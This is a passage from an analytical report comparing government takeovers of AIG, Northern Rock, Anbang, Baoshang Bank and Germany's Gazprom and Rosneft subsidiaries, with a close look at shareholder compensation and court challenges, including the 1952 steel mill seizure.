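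Poor information makes all of this worse. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 20/2025* (2025), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, highlights the IMF's complaint that data on smaller banks are missing, which may hide further weaknesses. Officials who don't know how large a loss is will find it hard to agree on who should bear it.

Chinese authorities can settle a case quickly when a buyer is available. They settled Bank of Jinzhou's in about two months, without a takeover order. The bank's auditors resigned at the end of May 2019, a week after the Baoshang takeover. By the end of July, three state-owned companies had agreed to invest, and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the parent of one of them, sent four executives to help run the bank.

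### Was the waiting useful preparation?

There is some evidence that Chinese officials used the months before a takeover to make the seizure itself safe. Xiao's group had shed its stakes in more than ten banks by June 2019, the South China Morning Post reports, so there was less left to seize. The regulators also gained experience. Li Guorong, one of the two leaders of the Baoshang team, had helped restructure a bank that belonged to Anbang. When regulators seized nine more of Xiao's companies at once in July 2020, officials said that careful assessments and efforts to calm the market after Baoshang had removed the danger of a wider crisis, according to Caixin's *How China Prevented a Local Bank Crisis From Snowballing* (2020).

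Britain's quick work at Bradford & Bingley, where the authorities had prepared in advance, also supports this view.

Baoshang is the main evidence against it, because its run-up was more than three times as long as Anbang's but its takeover was the disorderly one. Wang writes in *Is China losing control over its economy after Baoshang Bank failure?* that regulators acted "unexpectedly" and set off a chain reaction that weakened other small banks. A year later the central bank extended its control by six months and blamed the coronavirus. Reuters' *China's troubled Baoshang rescue exposes fault lines in bank reform drive* cites people familiar with the matter who said the difficulties had started well before the pandemic.

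Anbang's takeover went more smoothly, but eight months of inspections had left most of the investigation undone. Caixin reports that the restructuring team, 28 people from the regulator, needed almost a year to work out what the group owned and owed. They found more than 300 affiliated companies and 8,000 bank accounts. They also found that Wu had spent 40 million yuan of company money renting offices and hiring people to sit in them, to convince visiting regulators that Anbang's new shareholders were real businesses. Many assets were in the names of Wu and his associates, and officials had to go to court to recover them. The regulator approved a detailed restructuring plan only in March 2019, more than a year after its officials had taken charge.

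## What did the shareholders receive?

There is no public record of the state paying the old owners for their shares in any of the six main cases. AIG's shareholders kept about a fifth of the company, and Rosneft still has legal title to its German business. Nearly all the owners of the other four companies lost everything they held. Yet the four countries involved all promise some form of compensation when the state takes property. The owners got so little because of how each government decided what the shares were worth, or whether the owners had a valid claim to them.

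### Four promises of compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts normally set this at the property's market value on the day of the taking, based on what the owner lost, not what the government gained. The rule applies to lawful takings. If officials had no authority to take the property, the taking is an illegal exaction and the government must return it.

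Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights binds Britain and Germany. It lets a state deprive people of their possessions only in the public interest and under conditions laid down by law. The text doesn't mention compensation, but the European Court of Human Rights requires a fair balance between the interests of the public and those of the owner. In *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986), a case about aircraft and shipbuilding companies that Britain had nationalised, the court held that a state must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. It accepted that this could be less than the full market price and left parliaments wide discretion over the terms of nationalisation.

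Article 14 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, also distinguishes between limiting property and expropriating it. Parliament may define the content and limits of property, usually without paying compensation, but it may expropriate only for the public good and under a statute that regulates compensation. In its 2016 ruling on the closure of nuclear power stations, the Federal Constitutional Court held that an expropriation requires the property to pass to the state or to someone the state favours. Ordering an owner to shut a plant is therefore a limit on property, however much it costs the owner, although the court did order some compensation for the power companies. A trusteeship leaves title with the owner, so it too is a limit on property, for which the state usually owes no compensation.

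China's constitution lets the state expropriate private property (take ownership) or requisition it (take it for temporary use) in the public interest, and requires compensation for both. Article 117 of the Civil Code calls for "fair and reasonable" compensation, and an earlier statute with the same wording was in force when the regulator took over Anbang. But the article covers land, buildings and movable goods, and does not mention shares. Officials also did not describe the Anbang or Baoshang takeovers as expropriation or requisition, so they never had to work out what fair compensation would be.

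### Northern Rock without the state's money

Northern Rock's balance sheet for February 2008 showed £1.63 billion more in assets than in debts. The independent valuer, Andrew Caldwell, nevertheless valued its shares at nil.

The reason is that the Banking (Special Provisions) Act required anyone valuing a bank nationalised under it to assume that the Bank of England and the Treasury had withdrawn all their financial help and would give no more, apart from the Bank of England's ordinary lending to the market. For Northern Rock, the Treasury added the assumptions that the company could not continue as a going concern and was in administration, which the Act allowed but did not require.

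To illustrate the first assumption, suppose a bank has £100 of mortgages and £98 of debt, £24 of it owed to the state. Its shareholders' equity is £2. If the bank has to repay the state at once, it must sell mortgages, and buyers who know it is desperate might pay only 85p for each pound of loans. To raise £24, it has to sell mortgages with a book value of £28.24, at a loss of £4.24. That leaves £71.76 of mortgages and £74 of debt, a deficit of £2.24, so the shares are worth nothing.

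Caldwell did the same sum with real figures, which appear in the Upper Tribunal's *Nationalisation of Shares in Northern Rock plc* (2011), a ruling on shareholders' appeals against his decision. He had to find £25.4 billion for the Bank of England. He used £727 million of cash, £1.6 billion of government bonds at full value and £27.1 billion of mortgages at a 15% discount:

| £ million | Actual balance sheet | Used to repay the Bank | What remained |
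|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 106,315 | 29,445 | 76,870 |
| Debts | 104,686 | 25,377 | 79,309 |
| Surplus or deficit | 1,629 | −4,068 | −2,440 |

The result did not depend much on the exact discount. On these figures, anything above about 6.6% would have used up the whole surplus.

The shareholders mostly disputed the meaning of "withdrawn". Harbinger, an investment firm with an interest in about £277 million of preference shares (which rank ahead of ordinary shares for payment), argued that the word required assuming only that the Bank had *demanded* its money. An administrator could then have sold the assets over about five years, paid every creditor and the preference shareholders in full, and had a little left for ordinary shareholders. Alternatively, Harbinger proposed that Northern Rock could have repaid the Bank by handing over mortgages at book value. The Bank was in no great danger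 of losing its money, since it held security with a book value of £55 billion against loans of £25.3 billion.

The tribunal sided with Caldwell. If the Bank had to wait years for repayment, it would still be supporting Northern Rock, and the shareholders would benefit. Harbinger's own expert accepted the 15% discount if the mortgages had to be sold immediately, and the tribunal thought the figure was, if anything, generous to shareholders.

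Harbinger was right that the imagined sale was unrealistic. Nobody could have sold £27 billion of mortgages in a day in February 2008, and the Treasury, as the new owner, could keep them and collect the repayments. But the shareholders could only have waited for those repayments with public money, which the Bank was entitled to call back at any time. The better argument for the nil award is that they had no right to keep that money while they waited, and this does not depend on whether the sale was possible.

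The Treasury had also announced the basis for compensation a month before nationalisation, and SRM and RAB, the two main funds that later challenged it, bought more shares after the announcement, according to a note by the law firm CMS. The High Court expressed some sympathy for long-term shareholders, who had a better case for it, but would not compensate anyone for value that public support had created.

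Northern Rock's former shareholders received nothing, but they got a full explanation of why. The Treasury appointed Caldwell in September 2008 after a competitive tender and a recommendation from an expert committee. He published his methods for consultation and announced the nil value in March 2010. When shareholders complained, he reviewed it and reached the same answer that October. More than 440 of them appealed to the Upper Tribunal, which could send his decision back only if it was unreasonable.

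### A fifth of AIG

The US government had AIG create new shares instead of taking existing ones from its owners. This cut the old shareholders' stake from 100% to about 20%, so someone who had owned 1% of AIG now owned about 0.2%.

Starr International, a large shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, put the damage at about $40 billion. It used AIG's share price on 24 September 2008, the lowest in the three days after the final loan agreement, though the shares had that value only because of the rescue. The trial judge agreed that the government had acted illegally but awarded nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders "would most likely have lost 100 percent of their stock value", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Greenberg Will Appeal AIG Bailout Case Win Over Lack of Damages* (2015).

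Whether the shareholders gained or lost depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that AIG was worth $50 billion after the rescue. The old shareholders, diluted to a fifth of the company, then held stock worth $10 billion. In a bankruptcy, the likely alternative, they would probably have had nothing, so the rescue left them $10 billion better off. If the Federal Reserve had made the same loan for only interest and collateral, they would have kept close to $50 billion, so by that comparison they were about $40 billion worse off.

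The second comparison, with a loan that did not require shares, is plausible. *Fed's AIG takeover wrong but caused no damages* (Roth, 2015) reports that the judge found the government had treated AIG much more harshly than other financial institutions. But AIG had no right to a loan on any terms, so Starr needed to show that officials who could not lawfully ask for the shares would have lent the money anyway. They might well have done so, given how frightened they were of an AIG bankruptcy, but the judge compared the deal with bankruptcy instead.

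The Supreme Court made this reasoning less secure a week later in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. The case concerned a scheme that required raisin producers to set aside part of their crop for the government. The government argued that compensation should take into account that the scheme had raised the price of the raisins they kept. The court disagreed and used the market value of the raisins set aside. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the AIG ruling, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, argues that the same rule could have entitled Starr to the market price of AIG's shares, whatever they would have been worth without the loan. But the raisins would still have had a market value without the scheme, while AIG's shares might have had none without the rescue. The appeals court did not settle whether the rule applied to Starr.

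Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017) notes that the government later converted its stake into common stock and sold it. The zero award looked odd beside the government's $22.7 billion gain. The trial judge wrote that common sense suggested returning that money to the shareholders, but that the law based compensation on the owner's loss. The Federal Reserve (2015) took the outcome to confirm that it owed AIG's shareholders nothing.

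The old shareholders' one-fifth stake in AIG shrank in January 2011, when the Treasury exchanged its other investments in the company for common shares and raised its holding to about 92%. The old owners still had shares they could sell, and AIG recovered enough to repay its public support in 2012. No other group of former owners in the six cases ended up with anything so easy to turn into cash.

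### How Anbang's shares disappeared

Anbang's registered capital, the amount its owners had formally paid in, was 61.9 billion yuan when the regulator took over. In April 2018 the China Insurance Security Fund, the industry's state-run rescue fund, put in 60.8 billion yuan. This should have roughly doubled the registered capital, but Pan (2018) reported in *Bailout Fund Injects $9.66 Billion Into Anbang* that it stayed at 61.9 billion.

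The figure stayed the same because the regulator cancelled old capital as the new money came in. According to the regulator's statement, reported by China Banking News, some shareholders had paid for their shares with money that wasn't their own or had submitted forged documents. The regulator therefore revoked its earlier approvals of their shareholdings and of the capital increases. The fund's 60.8 billion yuan replaced the cancelled capital and gave the fund 98.23% of the company. The state-owned carmaker SAIC and oil company Sinopec held the rest, according to Wang (2018), *Anbang Now More Than 98%-Owned by Insurance Bailout Fund*.

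In the "transfer" of 98.23% of Anbang, the fund put its money into the company, and the announcements contain no mention of payment to the former shareholders, so it was not a sale. A valuer found Northern Rock's shares to be worthless. Anbang's regulator needed no valuation, because its position was that the shareholders should never have been allowed to own their shares.

If the regulator's account is accurate, this was fair to most of the owners. People who buy an insurer's shares with its policyholders' money, for instance, have put in nothing that the state could return. But the regulator accused only "some shareholders", and no private owners remained by the end of the takeover. The regulator did not publish which capital was fake. An honest private investor, if Anbang had one, would have had no public valuation to dispute.

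The regulator also had a second reason to think the old shares were worthless, although it did not rely on it in April. By June 2018 Anbang's liabilities exceeded its assets by 82.8 billion yuan, according to the AI-generated summary published with Caixin's *Anbang Insurance Gets Green Light to Start Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2024). If that figure includes the fund's injection, as the date suggests, the shortfall before it was about 144 billion yuan. No outside body appears to have publicly checked the size of the shortfall before the shares changed hands. Anbang got approval in principle to start bankruptcy proceedings only in August 2024, more than six years after its private owners lost their shares.

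The founder, Wu Xiaohui, lost other assets as well as his shares. The Shanghai court that sentenced him to 18 years in prison also confiscated 10.5 billion yuan of assets, Intelligent Insurer reported. The confiscation was a criminal penalty, separate from the restructuring.

The regulator had described the fund's investment as temporary. According to *CISF gives Anbang capital injection* (Li, 2018), Anbang was soon to choose new private shareholders so that the fund could leave safely. Finding them proved much harder than taking the shares. When the fund tried to sell Anbang's successor, Dajia, in 2021, nobody bid, and by early 2024 Dajia was looking for separate buyers for its annuity and property insurance units, as Caixin reports. The Chinese state made no obvious profit at the old owners' expense, whereas the US government arguably did at AIG.

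### Baoshang: a hole seven times the size of the equity

Baoshang's books showed equity of 31.8 billion yuan when officials took over. About 28 billion of that belonged to Tomorrow Group companies and about 3.5 billion to other shareholders. Inspectors then found a shortfall of 220 billion yuan, nearly seven times the equity.

The central bank announced in August 2020 that Baoshang's shareholders would lose everything, according to Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s First Bank Failure in Decades* (2020). Shareholders in a bankruptcy are usually paid only after every creditor, and Baoshang's creditors were not all paid in full. Institutions owed more than the guaranteed 50 million yuan recovered 90% on average and lost about 30 billion yuan in total. The central bank estimated that they would have recovered less than 60% without public money.

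China Banking News' *Baoshang Bank Set to Go Bankrupt* notes that the outside firms that established that Baoshang was insolvent worked for the takeover team. A court became involved only at the end. *Beijing Court Finalizes Baoshang Bank Liquidation* (Han, 2021) reports that in February 2021 the Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court found that the bank had assets of 447 million yuan and net liabilities of about 206 billion yuan. No creditor asked for a restructuring.

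The court's figures are a weak check on the takeover because they don't establish what Baoshang was worth on 24 May 2019, the day its shareholders lost control. They describe the bank at the end of October 2020. By then it had no business or employees left and officials had moved its good assets to two other banks, which would make any company look insolvent.

The loans themselves are better evidence. According to Caixin, all of Tomorrow's loans through shell companies, 150 billion yuan in total, went bad. That loss was more than four times the bank's equity, so the shares could have had value only if the takeover team was wrong about almost all of Tomorrow's debts. Tomorrow had little reason to complain, since most of the losses came from its own borrowing. The smaller shareholders had more reason. They lost about 3.5 billion yuan on paper because the majority owner had emptied the bank,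 and nobody compensated them for the years in which supervisors failed to stop it.

### Gazprom's shares and Rosneft's

Germany used one method that resembles the American rescue of AIG and another that puts off paying anyone. In November 2022 the economy ministry ordered Gazprom Germania's share capital cut to zero, which wiped out the old shares, whereas AIG's old shares had still represented a fifth of the company. A holding company owned by the federal government then bought about €226 million of new shares. The money went into the company, so Gazprom received none of it.

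The ministry justified the capital cut by saying that the company had more debts than assets. Russia had imposed sanctions on the company that May and stopped delivering gas, so it had to buy replacement gas at crisis prices while a German state bank lent it billions. In a German rescue, a capital cut makes the shareholders bear the losses before new investors come in. If the shares were already worthless, cancelling them took nothing of value. It would also have been odd for Gazprom to demand the value of a company that the Russian government had helped to ruin and that Gazprom had announced it was giving up. But the federal government gained the company through a measure its own ministry had ordered, without a public valuation like Northern Rock's.

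Rosneft is better off than Gazprom on paper. It still owns its two German companies and would be entitled to the proceeds if it sold them. The proceeds could be large, because the companies hold stakes in three working refineries. If Germany sells the former Gazprom Germania, the state keeps the money and Gazprom has no claim to it.

For now, though, Rosneft can't easily sell. A buyer has to satisfy the German government, and American sanctions on Rosneft make it hard to deal with the company or pay it. The ministry's open-ended order of February 2026 strengthens Germany's position and weakens Rosneft's, because a buyer can no longer count on the trusteeship running out.

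Germany has paid Rosneft nothing, on the principle that a trusteeship limits property but doesn't expropriate it. That principle was easy to accept for a six-month order, but it becomes harder to accept the longer the order lasts, because an owner who can never vote, collect profits or sell has little left except formal title. Even a very long trusteeship might not count as expropriation, since the constitutional test is still whether title is transferred. But a limit on property must also be proportionate, and German courts have sometimes required payment for a limit that was too severe. Rosneft could try that argument without proving expropriation.

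### Are Western owners compensated and Chinese owners not?

The payouts don't support this claim:

| Company | What happened to the old shares | Known payment from the state | Who judged their value or validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Diluted to about 20% | None | Trial judge, afterwards |
| Northern Rock | Passed to the Treasury | None | Independent valuer, then a tribunal |
| Gazprom Germania | Cancelled | None | Economy ministry |
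| Rosneft Deutschland | Still Rosneft's, without votes or profits | None so far | Nobody yet |
| Anbang | Approvals revoked, except for two state companies | None | Regulator |
| Baoshang Bank | Wiped out in bankruptcy | None | Firms hired by the takeover team, then a court |

Paying shareholders nothing is, if anything, easier to justify for the Chinese companies. *The Commencement of Bank Insolvencies in China* (Wang, 2023) discusses two common tests of insolvency: whether a company's assets cover its debts, and whether it has the cash to pay them when they fall due. Northern Rock failed the cash test from September 2007 but still had a surplus on its balance sheet when the state took it. Its shareholders lost that surplus because Parliament told the valuer to value the bank as if it did not have the loans. Baoshang failed the balance-sheet test by a huge margin, and Tomorrow's own unpaid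 debts had already wiped out its equity in the bank. Anbang apparently failed the balance-sheet test by a huge margin too.

Shareholders got a fuller explanation of the result in the West than in China. A Northern Rock shareholder could read how Caldwell got from £1.63 billion to zero, and could hire an expert to dispute the 15% discount. An Anbang shareholder got a short statement about forged documents. Germany doesn't fit this contrast well, because its ministry dealt with Gazprom's shares by its own order, much as the Chinese regulator did with Anbang's.

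These cases also can't show what happens when a state takes a healthy company. Five of the six companies were short of cash or insolvent when their owners lost control or shares, and in the sixth case, Rosneft Deutschland, the state hasn't taken the shares. Even a generous compensation rule can leave owners with nothing if their shares are worthless, so failing companies are a poor test of the rule. For a solvent company, such as a profitable AI developer, the American rule would normally require the full market price. China's "fair and reasonable" compensation might be similar, but neither the Anbang nor the Baoshang case shows how officials would calculate it.

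## Could the owners get a court to review the takeover?

Shareholders of AIG, Northern Rock and Rosneft Deutschland had their complaints heard in court, but no court stopped any of those takeovers while it was happening. Only the German judges ruled on the takeover's legality while the state was still in control. There is no known ruling on the Anbang or Baoshang orders. The main case of a court returning seized companies dates from 1952, when the US Supreme Court made President Harry Truman give back the country's steel mills.

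The times in the table run from the day officials took control.

| Case | Court | Question | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | US Court of Federal Claims, June 2015 | Could the government demand shares? | No, but no damages | 6 years 9 months |
| AIG | US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, May 2017 | Could shareholders sue over it? | No; 2015 finding set aside | 8 years 8 months |
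| AIG | US Supreme Court, March 2018 | Same | Refused to hear the case | 9 years 6 months |
| Northern Rock | High Court, February 2009 | Were the compensation rules lawful? | Yes | 12 months |
| Northern Rock | Court of Appeal, July 2009 | Same | Yes | 17 months |
| Northern Rock | Upper Tribunal, October 2011 | Was the nil valuation reasonable? | Yes | 3 years 7 months |
| Northern Rock | European Court of Human Rights, July 2012 | Did the compensation rules breach property rights? | Complaint inadmissible | 4 years 5 months |
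| Rosneft Deutschland | Federal Administrative Court, March 2023 | Was the trusteeship lawful? | Yes | 179 days |
| Steel mills | US Supreme Court, June 1952 | Could the president seize them? | No; mills returned | 55 days |

### AIG: a claim that belonged to the company

Starr sued on 21 November 2011, more than three years after the rescue. By then the government had begun selling its AIG shares, so it was too late to stop the takeover, and Starr asked for money. Nearly 275,000 other shareholders joined the case. Starr also sued the New York Fed in another federal court for breaching its duties to shareholders, but lost there and on appeal.

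The judge in the US Court of Federal Claims first asked whether the Federal Reserve had the power to demand shares. The government relied partly on a clause giving Reserve Banks the "incidental powers" they need to carry on banking. The judge held that Reserve Banks can use incidental powers only to help carry out powers that Congress has granted, and that Congress had never let them take a borrower's shares or run its business. AIG's directors had consented, but the judge held that consent is no defence to an illegal exaction.

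The Harvard Law Review comment on the ruling called this reading too narrow. Another court had interpreted the same words, in a different banking law, as covering anything "convenient or useful" for exercising an express power. Voting control could well be useful to a lender with $85 billion at risk in a badly managed company.

The judge's finding that the government had acted without authority supported Starr's illegal exaction claim but defeated its claim for just compensation, because only an authorised act can be a taking. For the illegal exaction claim, Starr had to prove an economic loss, and the judge found none because AIG would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

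Both sides appealed. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided the case on whether the claim belonged to the shareholders or to AIG, without ruling on either question. Under the law of Delaware, where AIG was incorporated, who owns a claim depends on who suffered the harm and who would receive the compensation.

Suppose a company has 20 shares worth $1 each. It issues 80 new shares, which should have brought in $80, but the buyer pays only $10. The company is now worth $30 and has 100 shares, so each is worth 30 cents. The old shareholders' shares have lost 70% of their value because the company received $70 too little. If the buyer pays the company the missing $70, every share is worth $1 again. The law therefore normally treats the claim as the company's.

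Starr replied that the deal was no different from seizing four out of every five shares. The appeals court disagreed, because a seizure takes something from a particular owner, while new shares dilute all shareholders equally. Delaware makes an exception when a controlling shareholder has the company issue new shares to it too cheaply. The court assumed that the government had great leverage over AIG as its only available lender, but this wasn't enough to make it a controlling party. A controlling party has to owe the shareholders a duty of loyalty, as a majority owner does, or actually direct the company's affairs.

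Only AIG could have sued, but in January 2013, a month after the government sold its last AIG shares, the company's board refused Starr's request to bring the case. The trial court then dismissed the claims that Starr had brought on AIG's behalf. After the 2017 ruling, nobody was left to contest whether the government had acted lawfully.

The form of the rescue therefore decided the case. If Washington had taken existing shares, as London did, the owners could probably have sued in their own names. There's no sign that officials chose new shares to prevent such a suit, although they did structure the deal to avoid a shareholder vote.

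Starr asked the Supreme Court whether a rule about standing could block a constitutional claim for money. According to its docket, the Court refused to hear the case on 26 March 2018, about nine and a half years after officials took control of AIG. The refusal doesn't mean the Court agreed with the lower court's ruling.

### Northern Rock: a dispute about the price

Northern Rock's former owners sued much sooner but asked for less, challenging only the compensation rules. The High Court of Justice noted at the start of its ruling that they accepted the nationalisation was lawful and in the public interest. The owners had little choice, since British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Courts can only declare that an Act conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights and leave Parliament to decide how to respond, so even a complete victory would not have returned the bank.

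The courts asked whether the rules were "manifestly without reasonable foundation". The High Court thought the government deserved somewhat less leeway than in earlier nationalisations, because it had chosen public ownership after comparing its cost to taxpayers with that of the alternatives. It still found the rules reasonable. The Court of Appeal gave the government wide leeway because it saw the loans and the nationalisation as one policy to protect the economy. The Supreme Court refused a further appeal in December 2009.

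The shareholders then took their case to the European Court of Human Rights (*Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom*, 2012). They argued that the government, like someone who saves perishable goods, deserved a reward but not the goods themselves. They blamed regulators for part of the bank's trouble. They pointed out that shareholders of two larger banks, Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, kept some value when the government rescued those banks a year later.

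The judges replied that the state had no duty to lend to Northern Rock, so its owners had no claim to the value the loan preserved. Paying them for that value would encourage other banks to take risks and count on a rescue. The shareholders also hadn't shown that regulators were negligent. The court unanimously declared the complaint "manifestly ill-founded".

This reasoning is persuasive about the loan, but the court gave little attention to the principle in its own case law that paying an owner nothing is normally justified only in exceptional circumstances, such as German reunification. It avoided having to apply that test strictly by saying that the rules didn't make a nil award inevitable, although in practice they made one very likely.

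Shareholders could separately challenge the valuation. Of the hundreds who did, only Harbinger argued its case at the hearing, according to the Upper Tribunal's *Northern Rock Applicants v Andrew Caldwell and HM Treasury* (2011). The chairman of the shareholders' action group attended part of the hearing but couldn't afford a lawyer and made no submissions. The tribunal also considered the written points that Harbinger hadn't raised.

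Harbinger lost again at the Court of Appeal in May 2013, more than five years after nationalisation. The judges split two to one against it, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds Northern Rock valuation* (2013), a note from the barristers who represented the valuer. The dissent suggests that the meaning of the valuation rules was less clear-cut than the shareholders' repeated defeats imply.

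The owners had also complained that they had no way to test the merits of the expropriation. The Court of Appeal held that judicial review met the requirement of a fair procedure, according to *SRM Global Master Fund LP v Treasury Commisioners*, Maitland Chambers' summary of the 2009 appeal. But on judicial review the judges asked only whether the government's policy had a reasonable basis, and no court ever asked whether nationalising Northern Rock was the right decision.

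### Rosneft: a ruling on the takeover itself

Rosneft sued 27 days after the German order was published, asking the court to cancel it and reverse everything done under it. The case went straight to the Federal Administrative Court. After a four-day hearing with witnesses, the court ruled on 14 March 2023, one day before the first six-month order was due to expire.

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's full judgment, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns* (2023), begins by rejecting the government's argument that Rosneft, as a company controlled by the Russian state, had no right to sue. The judges held that German company law gives voting rights to every shareholder, private or state-owned, German or foreign, and that anyone who loses those rights can ask a court whether the loss was lawful.

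The two German subsidiaries had sued alongside their parent companies, but withdrew in February 2023. The court didn't explain why in its judgment, but a company under trusteeship is unlikely to keep suing its trustee. The case continued because the parents could sue in their own names, which AIG's shareholders could not do.

The dispute over a prior hearing was closer. German law normally requires an authority to tell people what it plans to do to them and let them respond. The ministry said that months of talks had met this requirement. The court disagreed, because the ministry had never clearly said it planned to order a trusteeship, and had talked to the subsidiary instead of the owners.

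The ministry won on an exception for imminent danger. It applies if even a very short hearing would probably make the measure come too late, and the court said that judges must apply it strictly. The ministry's files contained several warnings from August 2022:

- Rosneft had asked its German subsidiary to pay for part of its oil in advance, and linked this to uninterrupted deliveries.
- Staff had reportedly received three months' salary early.
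- Later reports said that the parent wanted up to six months' payments in advance, about €1.8 billion, which was all the cash Rosneft Deutschland had.

The subsidiary's managers had also warned in July that Russia might retaliate against a trusteeship. The court concluded that Rosneft could have used even a brief hearing period to empty the companies. This is a strong argument for not warning the owner, but a government could usually make it about almost any owner who can move money quickly.

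The court also accepted the ministry's forecast that the companies might fail. Even a low probability of failure was enough because energy supply is so important, according to the court's press release, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2023). The judges assessed the danger based on what officials knew in September 2022, so the ministry didn't have to show that the companies would have collapsed.

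Rosneft also relied on Germany's 1989 investment treaty with the Soviet Union. The court said a six-month trusteeship was not expropriation under the treaty, because Rosneft kept its shares and the trustee could sell company assets only to preserve the business.

Rosneft took the case further. The record of the judgment lists a later decision by the Federal Constitutional Court, dated 20 November 2024. That decision evidently did not end the trusteeship, since the ministry renewed it in March 2025. If the decision counts as the final review, the process took 796 days rather than 179.

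The administrative court also continued to examine the renewals. In December 2023, it ordered the government to hand over unredacted passages from two consultants' reports (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Vorlage geschwärzter Unterlagen; Verlängerung der Treuhandverwaltung*, 2023). One examined whether rail tank wagons could replace lost refinery output.

Rosneft has challenged the open-ended order of February 2026 in a different court, the Higher Administrative Court for Berlin and Brandenburg, which received the suit on 30 March 2026, according to osna.fm's *Rosneft Sues German Government Over Control of PCK Refinery*. The case is now on hold, and the trusteeship continues in the meantime. The case may take longer than the first one because the losing side can normally seek a further appeal to the Federal Administrative Court on points of law.

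### China: a right to sue on paper

China's Administrative Litigation Law, passed in 1989 and revised in 2014 and 2017, also lets companies and individuals sue the government over official acts that infringe their rights. Article 12 lists examples that include freezing property, expropriation and interference with a company's right to run its business. The article doesn't mention takeover orders, but its wording is broad enough to cover them.

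An owner normally has six months to sue, and the court then has six months to reach a first judgment. The regulator must prove its act was lawful. Under article 70, a court can cancel an act for lack of evidence, misuse of the law, breach of procedure, abuse of power or obvious unreasonableness. If a Chinese court kept to the six-month deadline, it could rule on a takeover in about the time Rosneft's case took.

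A lawsuit doesn't normally suspend the official act. Article 56 lets a court suspend it if the owner would otherwise suffer losses that are hard to repair and suspension wouldn't harm the public interest. A regulator that had just taken over a bank to protect depositors could easily argue that suspension would harm the public interest.

It is less clear who could sue. A 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court says that a company's shareholders' meeting or board may sue in the company's name when officials interfere with its business. But in a takeover, the officials exercise the powers of both bodies. Shareholders could still argue that the order infringed their own rights, as Rosneft did, but a court might reply that the harm fell on the company. Suing would have been harder still for the owners of Anbang and Baoshang, because the men who controlled the two companies were already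 in custody.

The main published accounts of the two takeovers, by Caixin, Xinhua and officials who took part, do not mention a lawsuit against either order. Someone could still have sued and lost, or a court could have refused to accept the case, without it appearing in these accounts. Searching court records might not settle the question, because Chinese courts publish only some of their judgments and have put far fewer administrative ones online in recent years.

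Even if an owner got a hearing, the judges would find it difficult to cancel the takeover, because they would be overruling their own superiors. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and political bodies make the main decisions in a banking crisis.

Chinese courts were involved in both cases, but they decided other questions. In 2021, the Beijing court that Han reported on decided whether Baoshang could pay its debts, not whether regulators had been right to take it over in 2019.

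The criminal trials dealt with the founders' conduct. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court tried Wu Xiaohui of Anbang in March 2018 and convicted him of fraudulent fundraising and embezzlement in May, 76 days after the takeover. A higher court rejected his appeal that August. In August 2022, the same court that convicted Wu sentenced Xiao Jianhua to 13 years in prison for crimes including bribery and illegally taking deposits from the public, and fined his Tomorrow group 55 billion yuan. Xiao had by then been in custody for five and a half years.

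The verdicts support the regulators' claim that something was badly wrong at these companies. But nobody asked the judges to decide whether officials had met the legal conditions for a takeover or treated the other shareholders fairly. A founder can be guilty of fraud even if the order against the company is unlawful.

### The steel mills that went back

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies went to court within hours.

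The next day, a federal judge refused to block the seizure. Another judge, David Pine, ruled against the government three weeks later, but an appeals court suspended his ruling almost at once, so the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court then took the case before the appeals court had decided it. On 2 June, 55 days after Truman's order, it ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman returned the mills the same day, and the workers began a strike that lasted more than seven weeks.

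Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that the president's power to seize property had to come from the Constitution or an Act of Congress. No Act allowed this seizure, and Congress had rejected a proposal for such a power in 1947 when it rewrote the law on labour disputes. Truman's role as military commander didn't let him take over factories at home to keep them working.

The steel companies were better placed than AIG to challenge a takeover in court. They were solvent and had not asked for public money, so a court could return the mills without causing a bankruptcy. Their managers had stayed in charge and could sue immediately on the companies' behalf. Anthropic's managers also kept their posts and were able to sue the US government in 2026. AIG's board had agreed to the government's terms, and by the time Starr went to court only money was at stake.

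The government argued in 1952 that the companies should wait and claim compensation later. The court was unconvinced, partly because earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything if officials had taken their property unlawfully. Starr's case suggests that this concern was justified, because a finding that the government had acted illegally removed Starr's right to just compensation and left it with nothing.

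*Youngstown* protects owners less when a statute allows the seizure. Statutes authorized the British and German takeovers, and an American takeover under the Dodd-Frank Act would also have statutory authority. In such cases, the owners would have to show that officials had misused their power, which is much harder than showing that the officials had no power to seize the company.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit restrain officials?

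Even if courts rarely stop a takeover, officials may behave better because they expect to explain themselves to a judge. There is some evidence for this. The New York Fed had a "Doomsday Book", revealed in the AIG trial, that set out what the government could legally do in a crisis. The British Treasury feared lawsuits from Northern Rock's shareholders and, on legal advice, kept its distance from the company for months. The German ministry had emails and memos ready to justify acting without a hearing. The court found that the ministry had not given Rosneft a proper hearing, so *Redeker defends trusteeship over German Rosneft subsidiaries for Federal Government* (2023), written by the government's own lawyers, is too generous in saying that the case proved the rule of law could survive a crisis without compromise.

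A trial can also burden officials who don't have to pay damages. Ben Bernanke, Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner all had to testify about AIG, and the government had to hand over confidential legal advice. Officials who expect this have a reason to record why they acted.

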